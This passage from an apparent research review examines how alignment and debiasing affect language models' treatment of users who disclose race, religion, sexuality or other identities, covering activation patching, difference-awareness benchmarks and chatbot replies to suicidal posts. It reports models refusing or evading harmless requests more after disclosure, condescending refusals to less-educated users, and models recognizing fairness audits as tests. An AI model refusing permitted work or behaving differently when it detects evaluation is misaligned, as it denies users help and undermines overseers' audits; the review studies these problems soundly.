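The result also depends on how the model interpreted the two words. When the prompt began "Consider black and white purely as colors," the aligned model scored 93.6%, about the same as without that sentence. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two words, it scored 38.5%, a slight lean in the other direction. So the aligned model linked grenades and guilt with the word "black" but not with typically African-American names. Sun and colleagues count a response as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial,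 regardless of intent. By that standard 91.4% is a bad result, but the score for names is better evidence of how the model would treat people.

### Race or colour?

To find out which meaning the model was using, the team used a technique called activation patching on a smaller Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every word as a list of numbers, called activations. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see what changes.

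1. The researchers asked the model, "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color." They recorded the probability of each answer. They chose the word "something" because it made the two answers about equally likely.
2. They ran an implicit prompt and saved the activations for "black" and "white" at each layer.
3. They asked the question again, with the saved activations in place of those for "something", and recorded how the two probabilities changed.

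The race-blind score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over the layers:

Δ*P*(color) − Δ*P*(race).

A positive score means that the model represented the words more as colours.

| Words in the implicit prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

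The aligned model represented the ambiguous words almost exactly as it did when the prompt called them colours. It still had the concept of race, because names brought out a much stronger racial reading than before alignment. The unaligned model barely distinguished the three cases. Alignment may therefore have made the model more decisive about what the words meant, and colour is a reasonable guess when the other words are "walkman" and "grenade".

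Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's safety training takes effect only when the model detects that a prompt is about race, and that otherwise the model relies on associations from its pretraining.

### Making the model notice race

If this explanation is right, a model that interprets the words as referring to race should give fewer biased answers. The team tried two ways to make the aligned 8-billion-parameter model interpret them that way. Its implicit score was 97.3% before these changes.

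First, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white." The score fell to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had almost no effect after layer 18.

Second, they trained the model further on 431 examples, each pairing an ambiguous sentence about black and white with a statement clearly about race. In one version they adjusted only the first 20 layers, and in another only the last 12.

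| | Implicit score | Explicit score | Biased answers on BBQ | Responses with no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early layers trained | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late layers trained | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |

Training the early layers worked better on almost every measure, but the training examples contained more than the meaning of two words. One attributed the different experiences of Black and white employees to "corporate bias", so the model may have become less biased because it learned about discrimination. Replacing the activations is a cleaner test of the explanation, and it had a smaller effect.

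The smaller model's explicit score of 61.1% is another problem. The 70-billion-parameter model gave biased answers only to implicit prompts, but the smaller model gave them to explicit prompts too. The evidence about the mechanism therefore comes from a model that didn't show the contrast the mechanism is supposed to explain.

The study covers one family of models, one kind of task and one pair of words with an unusual double meaning. No user in it asks for help or discloses anything. Someone who writes "I'm Black" leaves little doubt about which meaning they intend, and the results for names suggest that the model would recognize that meaning. The experiment can't show whether that person would get a worse answer than someone who disclosed nothing.

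Other researchers have found a similar split between explicit and implicit bias. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reviews several such studies and extends the comparison to seven types of task and nine types of bias, including caste bias. But alignment doesn't always make models less sensitive to identity. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that demographic effects on hiring decisions were weak in pretrained models and stronger after alignment. Disabled candidates received the largest penalty and the least credit for their qualifications.

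### The argument from erasure

Erasure harms a group by making it or its experience invisible or unmentionable, and it doesn't require a hidden stereotype. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and distinguished two kinds of harm. A system causes allocational harm when it unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit. It causes representational harm when it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognize that it exists.

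Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm is bad in itself, even if nobody is later refused a loan. They also want researchers to explain which behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom. For example, a toxicity classifier that marks African-American English as offensive reinforces a prejudice that its speakers already face in schools, in court and when they look for housing.

A system can also lack a category for some people. For example, a program that guesses whether a name is male or female can't classify non-binary people correctly. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which models learn from text that rarely mentions non-binary people and then reproduce the omission. Readers take the output as a true picture of the world, writers leave non-binary people out of new text, and later models then learn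 from that text.

This cycle is a hypothesis. The researchers surveyed 19 non-binary people, most of whom could think of ways that language technology might harm them, such as an insurer's system rejecting a claim because the diagnosis didn't seem to match the patient's gender. But all 19 were familiar with AI, 17 were white, and the questions were about possible harms, so the survey doesn't show how common such harms are. The concern does apply to some mitigations. Demir and colleagues' gender pairs include only women and men, so their training could equalize the answers those two groups receive without helping non-binary users.

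Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, argue that making groups equal can erase them. They studied programs that label photographs and identified four harms: treating social groups as natural and fixed, stereotyping them, demeaning them, and erasing them. Reducing one harm can increase another. If a developer removes all labels for social groups, the program no longer has to decide who belongs to which group, but it might label a photograph of suffragists marching only "people", "walking" and "street". If the developer makes the labels for Black and white football players equally common, the program may stereotype them less but also hide how race affects their lives.

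Critics of colour-blindness among people make a similar point. If people ignore race, they also ignore past and present discrimination, so the remaining inequalities can seem to result from innate differences between groups. In their work on difference awareness, Wang and colleagues cite psychologists who go further and call colour-blindness a contemporary form of racism. Sun and colleagues are cautious about applying this research to models, because people can have strategic reasons for avoiding the subject of race that a model may not share.

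The argument against identity-blind AI can be set out in five steps.

1. To prevent bias, a developer trains or instructs a model not to let a category such as religion affect its answers.
2. The model then ignores the category even when it should change the answer.
3. People for whom the category matters get answers that leave out something they need, while other people lose nothing.
4. Tests that look for differences between groups show an improvement, because everyone gets the same answer.
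5. Over many conversations, the group's needs and experiences become harder to see.

Step 1 describes common practice, and step 4 follows from the design of the tests. Step 2 needs evidence. Low reward scores for identity terms could contribute to what step 2 describes, but nobody has traced their effect through to a chatbot's behavior.

Step 3 requires a way to tell erasure from harmless silence. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) lists six things that anyone alleging erasure should specify. The table applies them to two questions that a chatbot answers without mentioning religion.

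| | A woman who wears a hijab asks about a shop's ban on headwear | A Muslim tenant asks how to recover a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the answer erases | Her religion's bearing on the ban | Possibly the tenant's religion |
| Where to look | The chatbot's answer | The chatbot's answer |
| What the answer should reflect | Her message and employment law | The tenant's message and the law on deposits |
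| An unjust pattern it might repeat | Employers ignoring religious needs | None that the silence would repeat |
| A better alternative | An answer that covers religious accommodation | None, because the law is the same for everyone |
| How the answer plays the subject down | It omits accommodation | It doesn't |

Only the first answer is a case of erasure. It gives the woman the same text she would have received without mentioning her hijab, so raters would find a disclosure gap only if they judged each answer by how well it met that user's needs.

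### Setting aside what someone reports

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested whether recent models discard useful information when they try to ignore who it came from. In their experiment, a model must work out whether someone is drawing chips from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model then rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 means the model treats the report as uninformative and ignores it. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the researchers didn't tell the model this.

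Only the participant's description varied. In the paper's opening example, the model set aside the report in 13% of sessions (about 4 of 30) when the participant had no description, 17% (about 5 of 30) when he was a white schoolboy and 77% (about 23 of 30) when he was a Black schoolboy. In its explanation, the model wrote that it had not used the participant's race or age.

A participant's overall rating depends on two things: *d*, the average rating when the model does assess the report, and π, how often it sets the report aside. The formula is

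overall rating = *d* − π(*d* − 0.5).

The largest racial difference was in a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort. For Black participants, *d* was 0.85 and π was 0.46, so their overall rating was 0.69. For white participants, *d* was 0.81 and π was 0.09, so their overall rating was 0.78. An audit that dropped the ratings of 0.5 as non-answers would have found a slight advantage for Black participants.

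The effect didn't appear in every model. A larger OpenAI model set aside white participants' reports more often than Black participants', and Claude Opus 5 never set one aside. Trivial descriptions, such as "left-handed", also made models more likely to set a report aside, so part of the effect comes from describing the participant at all.

Instructing the model to treat the description as irrelevant backfired, because the model then set aside between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked better. When the researchers scored the ratings and showed the models whether each report had been true, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last of 12 rounds in four of the five model configurations tested.

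This is some evidence for step 2, because a model that claimed to ignore race discarded useful information from Black participants. But Arnold and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't show that alignment caused this. The participants were also third parties whom the researchers described, not users who disclosed something about themselves.

### Questions on which groups differ

Wang and colleagues tested step 2 with questions whose correct answer depends on the group. Some are descriptive, or factual, questions, such as whether Black or white workers are overrepresented in an occupation. Others are normative and depend on a value judgment, such as whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest with a cash prize.

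The researchers built four sets of descriptive questions and four of normative ones, with 2,000 questions in each set. In half of each set, the correct answer picks out one of two groups, while in the other half it treats them the same. Few existing tests include questions whose correct answer distinguishes between groups. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks the team reviewed, 32 were based on the idea that a model should treat all groups alike.

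They used two scores. Suppose that, on the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, a model picks the right group *A* times, the wrong group *B* times, and neither group *C* times. On the other 1,000 questions, it wrongly picks one group *D* times and the other *E* times. Then

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*).

DiffAware measures how often the model correctly distinguishes between groups when the difference matters. CtxtAware falls when the model distinguishes between them where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one third on both. A cautious model that picks the right group 300 times and wrongly picks a group on 50 of the other questions scores 0.30 on DiffAware and 0.86 on CtxtAware. A model that always picks a group, and gets 900 right, scores 0.90 and 0.47.

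Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two standard fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on either of the new scores. More capable models generally had higher CtxtAware scores, but their DiffAware scores were no better.

The team then gave three of the larger models four debiasing instructions from earlier research. One asked for an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes. Another asked the model to answer as if the request had revealed no protected characteristics, which Zhang and colleagues had tried to achieve by editing requests. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, especially on normative questions. The exception was the asylum set, perhaps because the instructions made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups. Some factual answers changed too. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in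 an occupation might answer that neither men nor women were.

Ordinary chatbot use can produce the same kind of mistake. When asked to avoid stereotypes and suggest actors to play the last emperor of China, Google's Gemini listed Benedict Cumberbatch first.

These results support step 2 for debiasing instructions but not for post-training as a whole. Wang and colleagues compared five models with their pretrained versions and found that instruction tuning had improved both scores.

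The scores also depend heavily on how researchers word the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that across 22 combinations of prompts, Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 on questions about affirmative action, but only from 0.22 to 0.34 on legal questions. Some of the effect of a debiasing instruction could therefore come from changing the prompt, whatever the instruction says. But that wouldn't easily explain why four different instructions nearly always lowered the score.

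A low DiffAware score doesn't always mean that a model has ignored a group. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* leaves out the descriptive questions because a model may get them wrong by not knowing the facts. On the normative questions, its proposed method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, so at least some of the weakness seems fixable.

All of these are multiple-choice questions about groups. They don't show what happens when a user discloses an identity and asks for advice.

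### Reasons to leave identity out

A model that pays more attention to identity may use it badly. When Wang and colleagues told models to recognize legitimate differences between groups, DiffAware rose on the normative questions, but CtxtAware generally fell, as the models also began to differentiate where they should have treated people alike. A user could then get an answer like the mortgage recommendation in Demir and colleagues' experiment, which steered a woman to the safer loan because of assumptions about women's careers.

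People also disagree about what they want from these systems. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023), some people wanted a system to adapt its language to cultural differences and social norms, while others thought this unnecessary, too hard to do well, or likely to produce false assumptions. Attention to a disclosed identity can also be unwelcome. For most requests, participants in the survey about personalized chatbots preferred a neutral answer.

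Katzman and colleagues add that leaving a group unnamed can protect its members from surveillance or violence. This is a stronger reason for a program not to guess the identity of a stranger in a photograph than for a chatbot to ignore an identity that a user chose to disclose. A user who discloses their identity may still not want it to affect every answer.

The hardest objection to answer is that people dispute which differences matter. Wang and colleagues' questions about affirmative action assume that employers need it to correct historical discrimination. Someone who rejects that view would answer many of the questions differently, and a model that did the same would get a low DiffAware score without overlooking any facts. Debiasing instructions lowered scores most on normative questions, so part of the drop may reflect a change in the values the model expressed. The smaller drop on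 descriptive questions is better evidence of blindness, because those questions have correct answers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and advise people to choose the question sets that match their purpose and values rather than average the scores across all eight. For facts, they suggest letting models look up reliable sources. When the right treatment is unclear, they favour giving users a choice, as some translation tools do with the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". This would suit the Muslim tenant, but the woman asking about the headwear ban shouldn't have to choose, because an answer to her question is incomplete without the law on religious accommodation.

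## Chatbot answers to people who disclose an identity in distress

A chatbot can also give too much weight to a disclosed identity. If someone writes that they are lonely and mentions being bisexual, the chatbot may reply warmly but attribute the loneliness to their bisexuality. Counting refusals would not reveal this problem, because the chatbot answered.

### Suicidal posts with one added sentence

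Goel and colleagues looked for both problems. They took posts from a Reddit forum for people considering suicide, of which 654 expressed suicidal thoughts and 153 expressed loneliness or feeling unloved but didn't mention suicide. They added 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. They left out posts that already mentioned any of the kinds of identity they were testing, so any link between identity and distress in an answer had to come from the model.

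Six models answered every post under all 16 conditions, once after a simple request for a kind and helpful reply and once after a longer protocol that the team wrote with a clinician. GPT-5-nano judged the roughly 250,000 answers. An answer counted as a refusal if it declined to respond, only referred the writer to someone else, or offered reassurance that would fit almost any post. The table shows refusal rates for the suicidal posts from Reddit after the simple request.

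| Model | No disclosure | Student or teacher | Majority identities | Marginalized identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.9% | 17.7% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.2% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 13.5% |

With all 13 identities weighted equally, the disclosure gap in refusals ranges from −0.6 percentage points for Llama to +1.1 for Phi-4-mini. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini had the largest increases, but both refused users who said they were students or teachers slightly more often than users who disclosed a demographic identity, so the increases probably had little to do with demographic groups.

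Refusal rates varied more between single identities. Llama refused 17.4% of posts that began "I'm Muslim" and 9.8% of those that began "I'm Christian", though it also refused 17.6% of those that began "I'm White". No other model had a gap of more than 1.2 points between Muslims and Christians. Some answers treated "Christian" as the writer's name, which might have affected the comparison.

How often a chatbot recognized the risk of suicide depended far more on the model than on the user's identity. Phi-4-mini recognized it in about half of its answers and Gemini in 96% to 98%, but within each model the rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by less than two percentage points. The same was true of how often the models gave a crisis line or another emergency contact.

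### Causes that the writer never gave

The answers did differ in how they explained the distress. The judge recorded whether each answer presumed or suggested, without any basis in the post, that the writer's identity was a cause of it. These are the rates for the same 654 posts.

| Model | No disclosure | Majority identities | Marginalized identities | Marginalized identities, clinician protocol |
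|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.7% | 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The difference was larger on the self-harm posts. Gemini blamed a marginalized identity in 8.7% of its answers and a majority identity in 0.3%, and Qwen's rates were 8.9% and 0.2%.

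The first column should be zero, because the writer disclosed no identity to blame. Any rate above zero there means that the judge wrongly flagged some answers or the models sometimes guessed an identity, so a rate as low as Llama's 0.4% is no evidence of an effect. The judge could also have missed cases. One of the researchers checked 50 answers and agreed with the judge on 24 of the 25 it had flagged and all 25 it hadn't. Because that sample is small, the judge could still have missed an attribution in up to one in nine of the other unflagged answers.

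The next table pools the results from the six models and breaks them down by identity. A tailored resource is one for people of that identity, such as Trans Lifeline.

| Disclosure | Blamed, suicidal posts | Blamed, loneliness posts | Blamed, self-harm posts | Tailored resource, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
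| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Christian | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Teacher | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Immigrants fared worst, as the models were most likely to blame their distress on their identity and almost never pointed them to help meant for immigrants. Gemini linked the writer's distress to being an immigrant in 34% of its answers to the self-harm posts.

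Teachers, students and people with majority identities fared about the same as those who disclosed nothing, so the penalty falls on particular groups rather than on everyone who shares something personal. The disclosure gap is an average over all 13 identities, so the 3.7-point gap on the loneliness posts greatly understates what an immigrant would encounter.

### Is a sympathetic guess a penalty?

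One post came from someone who wanted to die and worried about their husband's reaction. The model's reply mentioned "shame about your emotions" when the post began "I'm straight", but the same sentence had "shame about your bisexuality" when the post began "I'm bisexual". Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering. The term comes from research on medical students who wrote kindly about refugee patients but saw them mainly through the hardships they assumed refugees had.

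It can be reasonable for the models to link a writer's distress to their identity. Stigma and discrimination do contribute to distress in marginalized groups, so the guess will sometimes be right, and a writer who hadn't made the connection might be glad of it. People also tend to mention what they think is relevant. The researchers inserted the identity statements into other people's posts, but someone who really opened a message about despair with "I'm an immigrant" might well be hinting at a cause.

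That defence would justify asking a question, but not telling a person what they are ashamed of. It's weakest where the chatbot's guess replaced something the writer had described, as when it brought up immigration status instead of money worries. In such a case, the same person would have got a better answer by not disclosing their identity. In other cases, it's harder to say whether disclosure made the answer worse. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported explanation isn't necessarily false or harmful. They worry that a wrong one could make a suicidal person stop talking to the chatbot, but this is a guess, because they studied single replies and no users.

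### ChatGPT and LGBTQIA+ disclosures

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, found much the same in a smaller study of ChatGPT 5.3. They took 50 questions that people had sent to a counselling website about depression, anxiety, self-esteem or breakups. They asked each question unchanged, then with a statement that the writer was straight, then with one that the writer was, for example, a lesbian or transgender. They ran every version three times and read all 450 answers themselves.

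| Behaviour, in at least one of three runs | No disclosure | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gave an incomplete answer | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Mentioned the identity | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Dwelt on it unnecessarily | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Treated the writer in a discriminatory way | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

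ChatGPT never avoided a question. But when a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, it suggested that he might have used humour "as a social shield" against rejection. It told another gay man, who had asked about depression caused by chronic pain, not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man". Its answers to straight writers contained nothing like this. It told a straight person with the winter blues that being straight made no difference to the advice.

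The clearest penalty in the study was also the only case of incomplete answers. A mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. When the mother disclosed that she was a lesbian, all three answers contained comfort but no practical advice, though one included an offer to provide it if she wanted. The same question without the disclosure didn't get answers like these.

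The counts can make the problem look more common than it was, because a question was marked "yes" if just one of its three runs showed the problem. ChatGPT dwelt unnecessarily on the identity in at least one run for 9 of the 50 questions, which means 9 to 27 of its 150 answers, or 6% to 18%. Dwelling on the identity is a broader category than blaming the distress on it, but the lower end of that range is close to the rates that Goel and colleagues found for Gemini and Qwen.

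One odd result casts some doubt on the procedure. A woman who had disclosed no sexual orientation asked about hearing voices, and the recorded answer reassured her about being bisexual. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as the model's mistake. But they used the ordinary ChatGPT app, which can carry information between chats, and copied the answers into a spreadsheet by hand, so the app's memory or a copying error could have put a bisexual person's answer in the wrong place. They also had no neutral disclosure, though the straight condition partly serves as one.

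### Worse answers from older models

The best-known evidence that chatbots serve some people worse comes from factual questions, not from people in distress. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the results with a control prompt containing only the question. The conference version came out in March 2026, but the models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released by April 2024.

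Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% in the control. For Americans and for educated foreigners, it refused between 3.0% and 3.8%. The other two models did not refuse any group more often than the control. When a man from a Russian village asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude told him that it would rather talk about his fishing or his cars.

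The researchers admit that many of the biographies were caricatures. The Russian one includes "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", so Claude may have been reacting to the nonfluent English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a further experiment, using pairs of biographies with very similar language and the same hobbies that differed only in education. The table shows the share of school science questions that each model answered correctly.

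| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 hardly changed, though it had done worse on a test of common misconceptions when the less educated biographies were caricatures. Llama lost accuracy with every biography, even the educated American's, apparently because there was a biography at all. Of the three models, only Claude treated one kind of user much worse than the others. Disclosure could also help, as when Claude's score on the misconceptions test rose from 78.2% in the control to 82.2% for a Chinese PhD student.

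Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In some of these, Claude seems to have mistaken the user's biography for its own. One reply begins with a stage direction about speaking broken English and continues, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The models tested by Vijjini and colleagues made the same mistake when they weren't told they were assistants, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues told Claude only to pick one of the answers. The user still got no answer, but the cause may have been role-play more than contempt.

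### When disclosure does lead to refusals

Disclosing an identity doesn't consistently lead to refusals, but it makes some models more evasive on some tasks. *Dialect vs Demographics* asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 sentences on race, gender, religion and politics. The model rarely refused outright, but it evaded the task 95 times when the user disclosed nothing, usually by asking for the full prompt, and 630 times when the user said he was a Black man and a sales executive.

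Only part of this large gap is specific to the Black version of the statement. The White and Singaporean versions each led to about 420 evasions on average, so all three made Gemma much less reliable. The study didn't test a version that mentioned only the job, so it is unclear whether race contributed to the increase common to all three. The other model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused anyone.

Yildirim did include a bland biography, and it had a large effect of its own on harmless agent tasks.

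| Model | No biography | Bland biography | With mental-health disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The first increase in refusals was statistically significant for both Claude models. The second was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the extra eight points for Opus are worth testing again.

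None of these results shows that a debiasing measure made the models behave this way. Because Claude said in one refusal that a question was outside the user's life experience, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences taught it to withhold information from people it might mislead. That is plausible, but they had no version of Claude from before that training to compare. The tendency to attribute an immigrant's despair to immigration could also come from safety training, from an effort to make models culturally sensitive, or from how people write about immigrants.

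### What the clinician protocol changed

Goel and colleagues tested a mitigation protocol with and without disclosure. The protocol requires the model to silently classify each post as crisis, elevated or standard. In a crisis, the reply must express concern, acknowledge the distress in a sentence or two, give emergency contacts, encourage the writer to reach someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe. It should stay under about 150 words and offer no general advice.

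With these instructions, the models gave crisis resources in 93% to 100% of their answers, and refusals became rarer in all six models. The disclosure gap in refusals was between −1.5 points and zero, so people who disclosed an identity were refused no more often than those who didn't. This is good evidence that a safety measure needn't cause models to refuse people more often when they disclose an identity, although the protocol targeted suicide risk, not differences between groups.

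The protocol also reduced unsupported attributions to marginalized identities, from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. It never mentions identity, so the attributions probably fell because short, scripted replies leave little room to speculate about the writer. Disabled people benefited least. The share of Qwen's answers that blamed their disability fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, and MedGemma's share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

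A drawback was that the models engaged less with identity in general, including where it might have helped. A developer who went further and made the chatbot answer as though the user had disclosed nothing would remove nearly all the tailored resources along with the bad guesses. For gay writers of suicidal posts, this would remove about 12 referrals for every unsupported explanation it prevented. For immigrants, it would prevent about six such explanations for every referral lost. Referrals and unsupported explanations aren't equally important, and a referral can be a poor fit, but a blanket rule would clearly be much worse for some groups than for others. It would also invite accusations of erasing users' identities.

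Goel and colleagues advise against identity-blind answers for this reason. They distinguish between acknowledging an identity, asking whether it matters, and declaring it the cause of the distress. Only the last needs evidence from the writer. Callihoo and colleagues similarly propose that a disclosure shape an answer only when it is clearly connected to the problem. A chatbot could give a trans writer Trans Lifeline's number without claiming to know why they are in distress. Neither study tested instructing a chatbot to do this.

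## Testing whether a mitigation has created a new asymmetry

An audit to find out whether a mitigation has made disclosure costly has five steps.

1. Sort the test requests by whether the user's identity matters to a good answer.
2. Write each request with no disclosure, with a neutral disclosure and with several identities, and vary the wording.
3. Run every version through the model before and after the mitigation.
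4. Score accuracy, refusals, tone, unsolicited commentary and use of relevant identity.
5. Report each group's scores as well as the gaps.

### Preparing the requests

Auditors should label the requests before they see any answers, so that the results can't influence the labels. The invariant, dependent and agnostic labels that Demir and colleagues used would work here, along with their rule that anyone who labels a request "dependent" must name the specific content that should differ.

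The sorting determines what counts as a fair baseline. The answer a model gives when users don't disclose their identity is a fair baseline for the tenant's question about a deposit, but not for the woman's question about a ban on headwear. Auditors should score her answer against what she needs to know, then check whether that score fell after the mitigation.

Goel and colleagues' 16 conditions, with "student" and "teacher" as controls, are a good model for the second step, except that every disclosure had the same form. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six common ways of conveying a user's identity across seven models. Results for the different cues mostly correlated, but the choice of cue could change the conclusion about bias. Gemma became much more evasive in *Dialect vs Demographics* when users stated their race, but it almost never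 evaded the task when the instruction imitated African-American English.

The tenant might write "I'm Muslim", "As a Muslim renter, I'm worried about my deposit" or "I've rented here for two years, and I'm Muslim". Each wording needs a matching version with "teacher". Otherwise, a difference between the responses to the Muslim and the teacher could come from the length or position of the disclosure.

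A language model can write these versions, but someone has to check them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a model write paired job, loan and university applications that were supposed to differ in only one attribute. A quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes because the edits had also changed something else.

### Running the model before and after

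The "before" and "after" models should differ only in the mitigation. If the mitigation is part of a longer training run, the "before" model should have had the same training without it. Demir and colleagues trained a version with ordinary GRPO for this reason. If the mitigation is a filter, auditors can turn it off.

Testing between stages can also show which stage introduced a change. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developer released a copy after each stage of training, in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They had each copy write stories about fictional workers. When the prompt didn't give the worker's gender, the first stage of post-training raised the odds that the model made the worker a woman to 2.3 times the pretrained model's odds. That ratio rose to 2.8 after the second stage and 3.1 after the third.

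The first jump is hard to interpret because the pretrained model couldn't follow instructions and needed a differently worded prompt. The later increases, of about 20% and 13%, were measured with identical prompts, so they are better evidence that training changed the model.

When the prompt stated a gender, the content of stories about men became much more varied after post-training. Stories about women became slightly more varied after the first stage, but by the later stages the increase was no longer statistically significant. Testing only the finished model could have revealed the difference between the two sets of stories, but not when it arose.

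The model may also behave differently if it recognizes the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models assess job and loan applications and prioritize emergency patients. When four candidates' files differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the files also differed in quality. Auditors should therefore send each version of a request in a separate conversation, without stored memory, so that the versions never appear side by side.

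### Scoring the answers

Each score needs its own standard, which depends on whether identity is relevant. The table applies the five scores to two requests.

| Score | Muslim tenant asks about a deposit | Woman who wears a hijab asks about a headwear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct deadline and procedure | Correct employment law |
| Refusal | None | None |
| Tone | As warm and direct as with no disclosure | As warm and direct as for other applicants |
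| Commentary | No remarks about religion | Only remarks that bear on the ban |
| Use of relevant identity | Not applicable | Explains religious accommodation |

Auditors should score refusals and lecturing separately. If a mitigation made refusals rarer but added a lecture to every answer, an average of the two scores might not change.

Auditors should also report each group's score, because a single measure, such as the spread that Zhang and colleagues used, can hide a loss that every identity shares.

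### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 requests per condition, and the user's identity is irrelevant to all of them. The numbers below are invented, and each score is the share of answers that are correct and complete.

| | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 80% | 82% | +2 |
| "I'm a teacher" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Identity A | 79% | 72% | −7 |
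| Identity B | 71% | 72% | +1 |
| **Group gap** (A minus B) | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Disclosure gap** (average of A and B, minus no disclosure) | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Teacher minus no disclosure | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Average of A and B, minus teacher | −5 | −8 | −3 |

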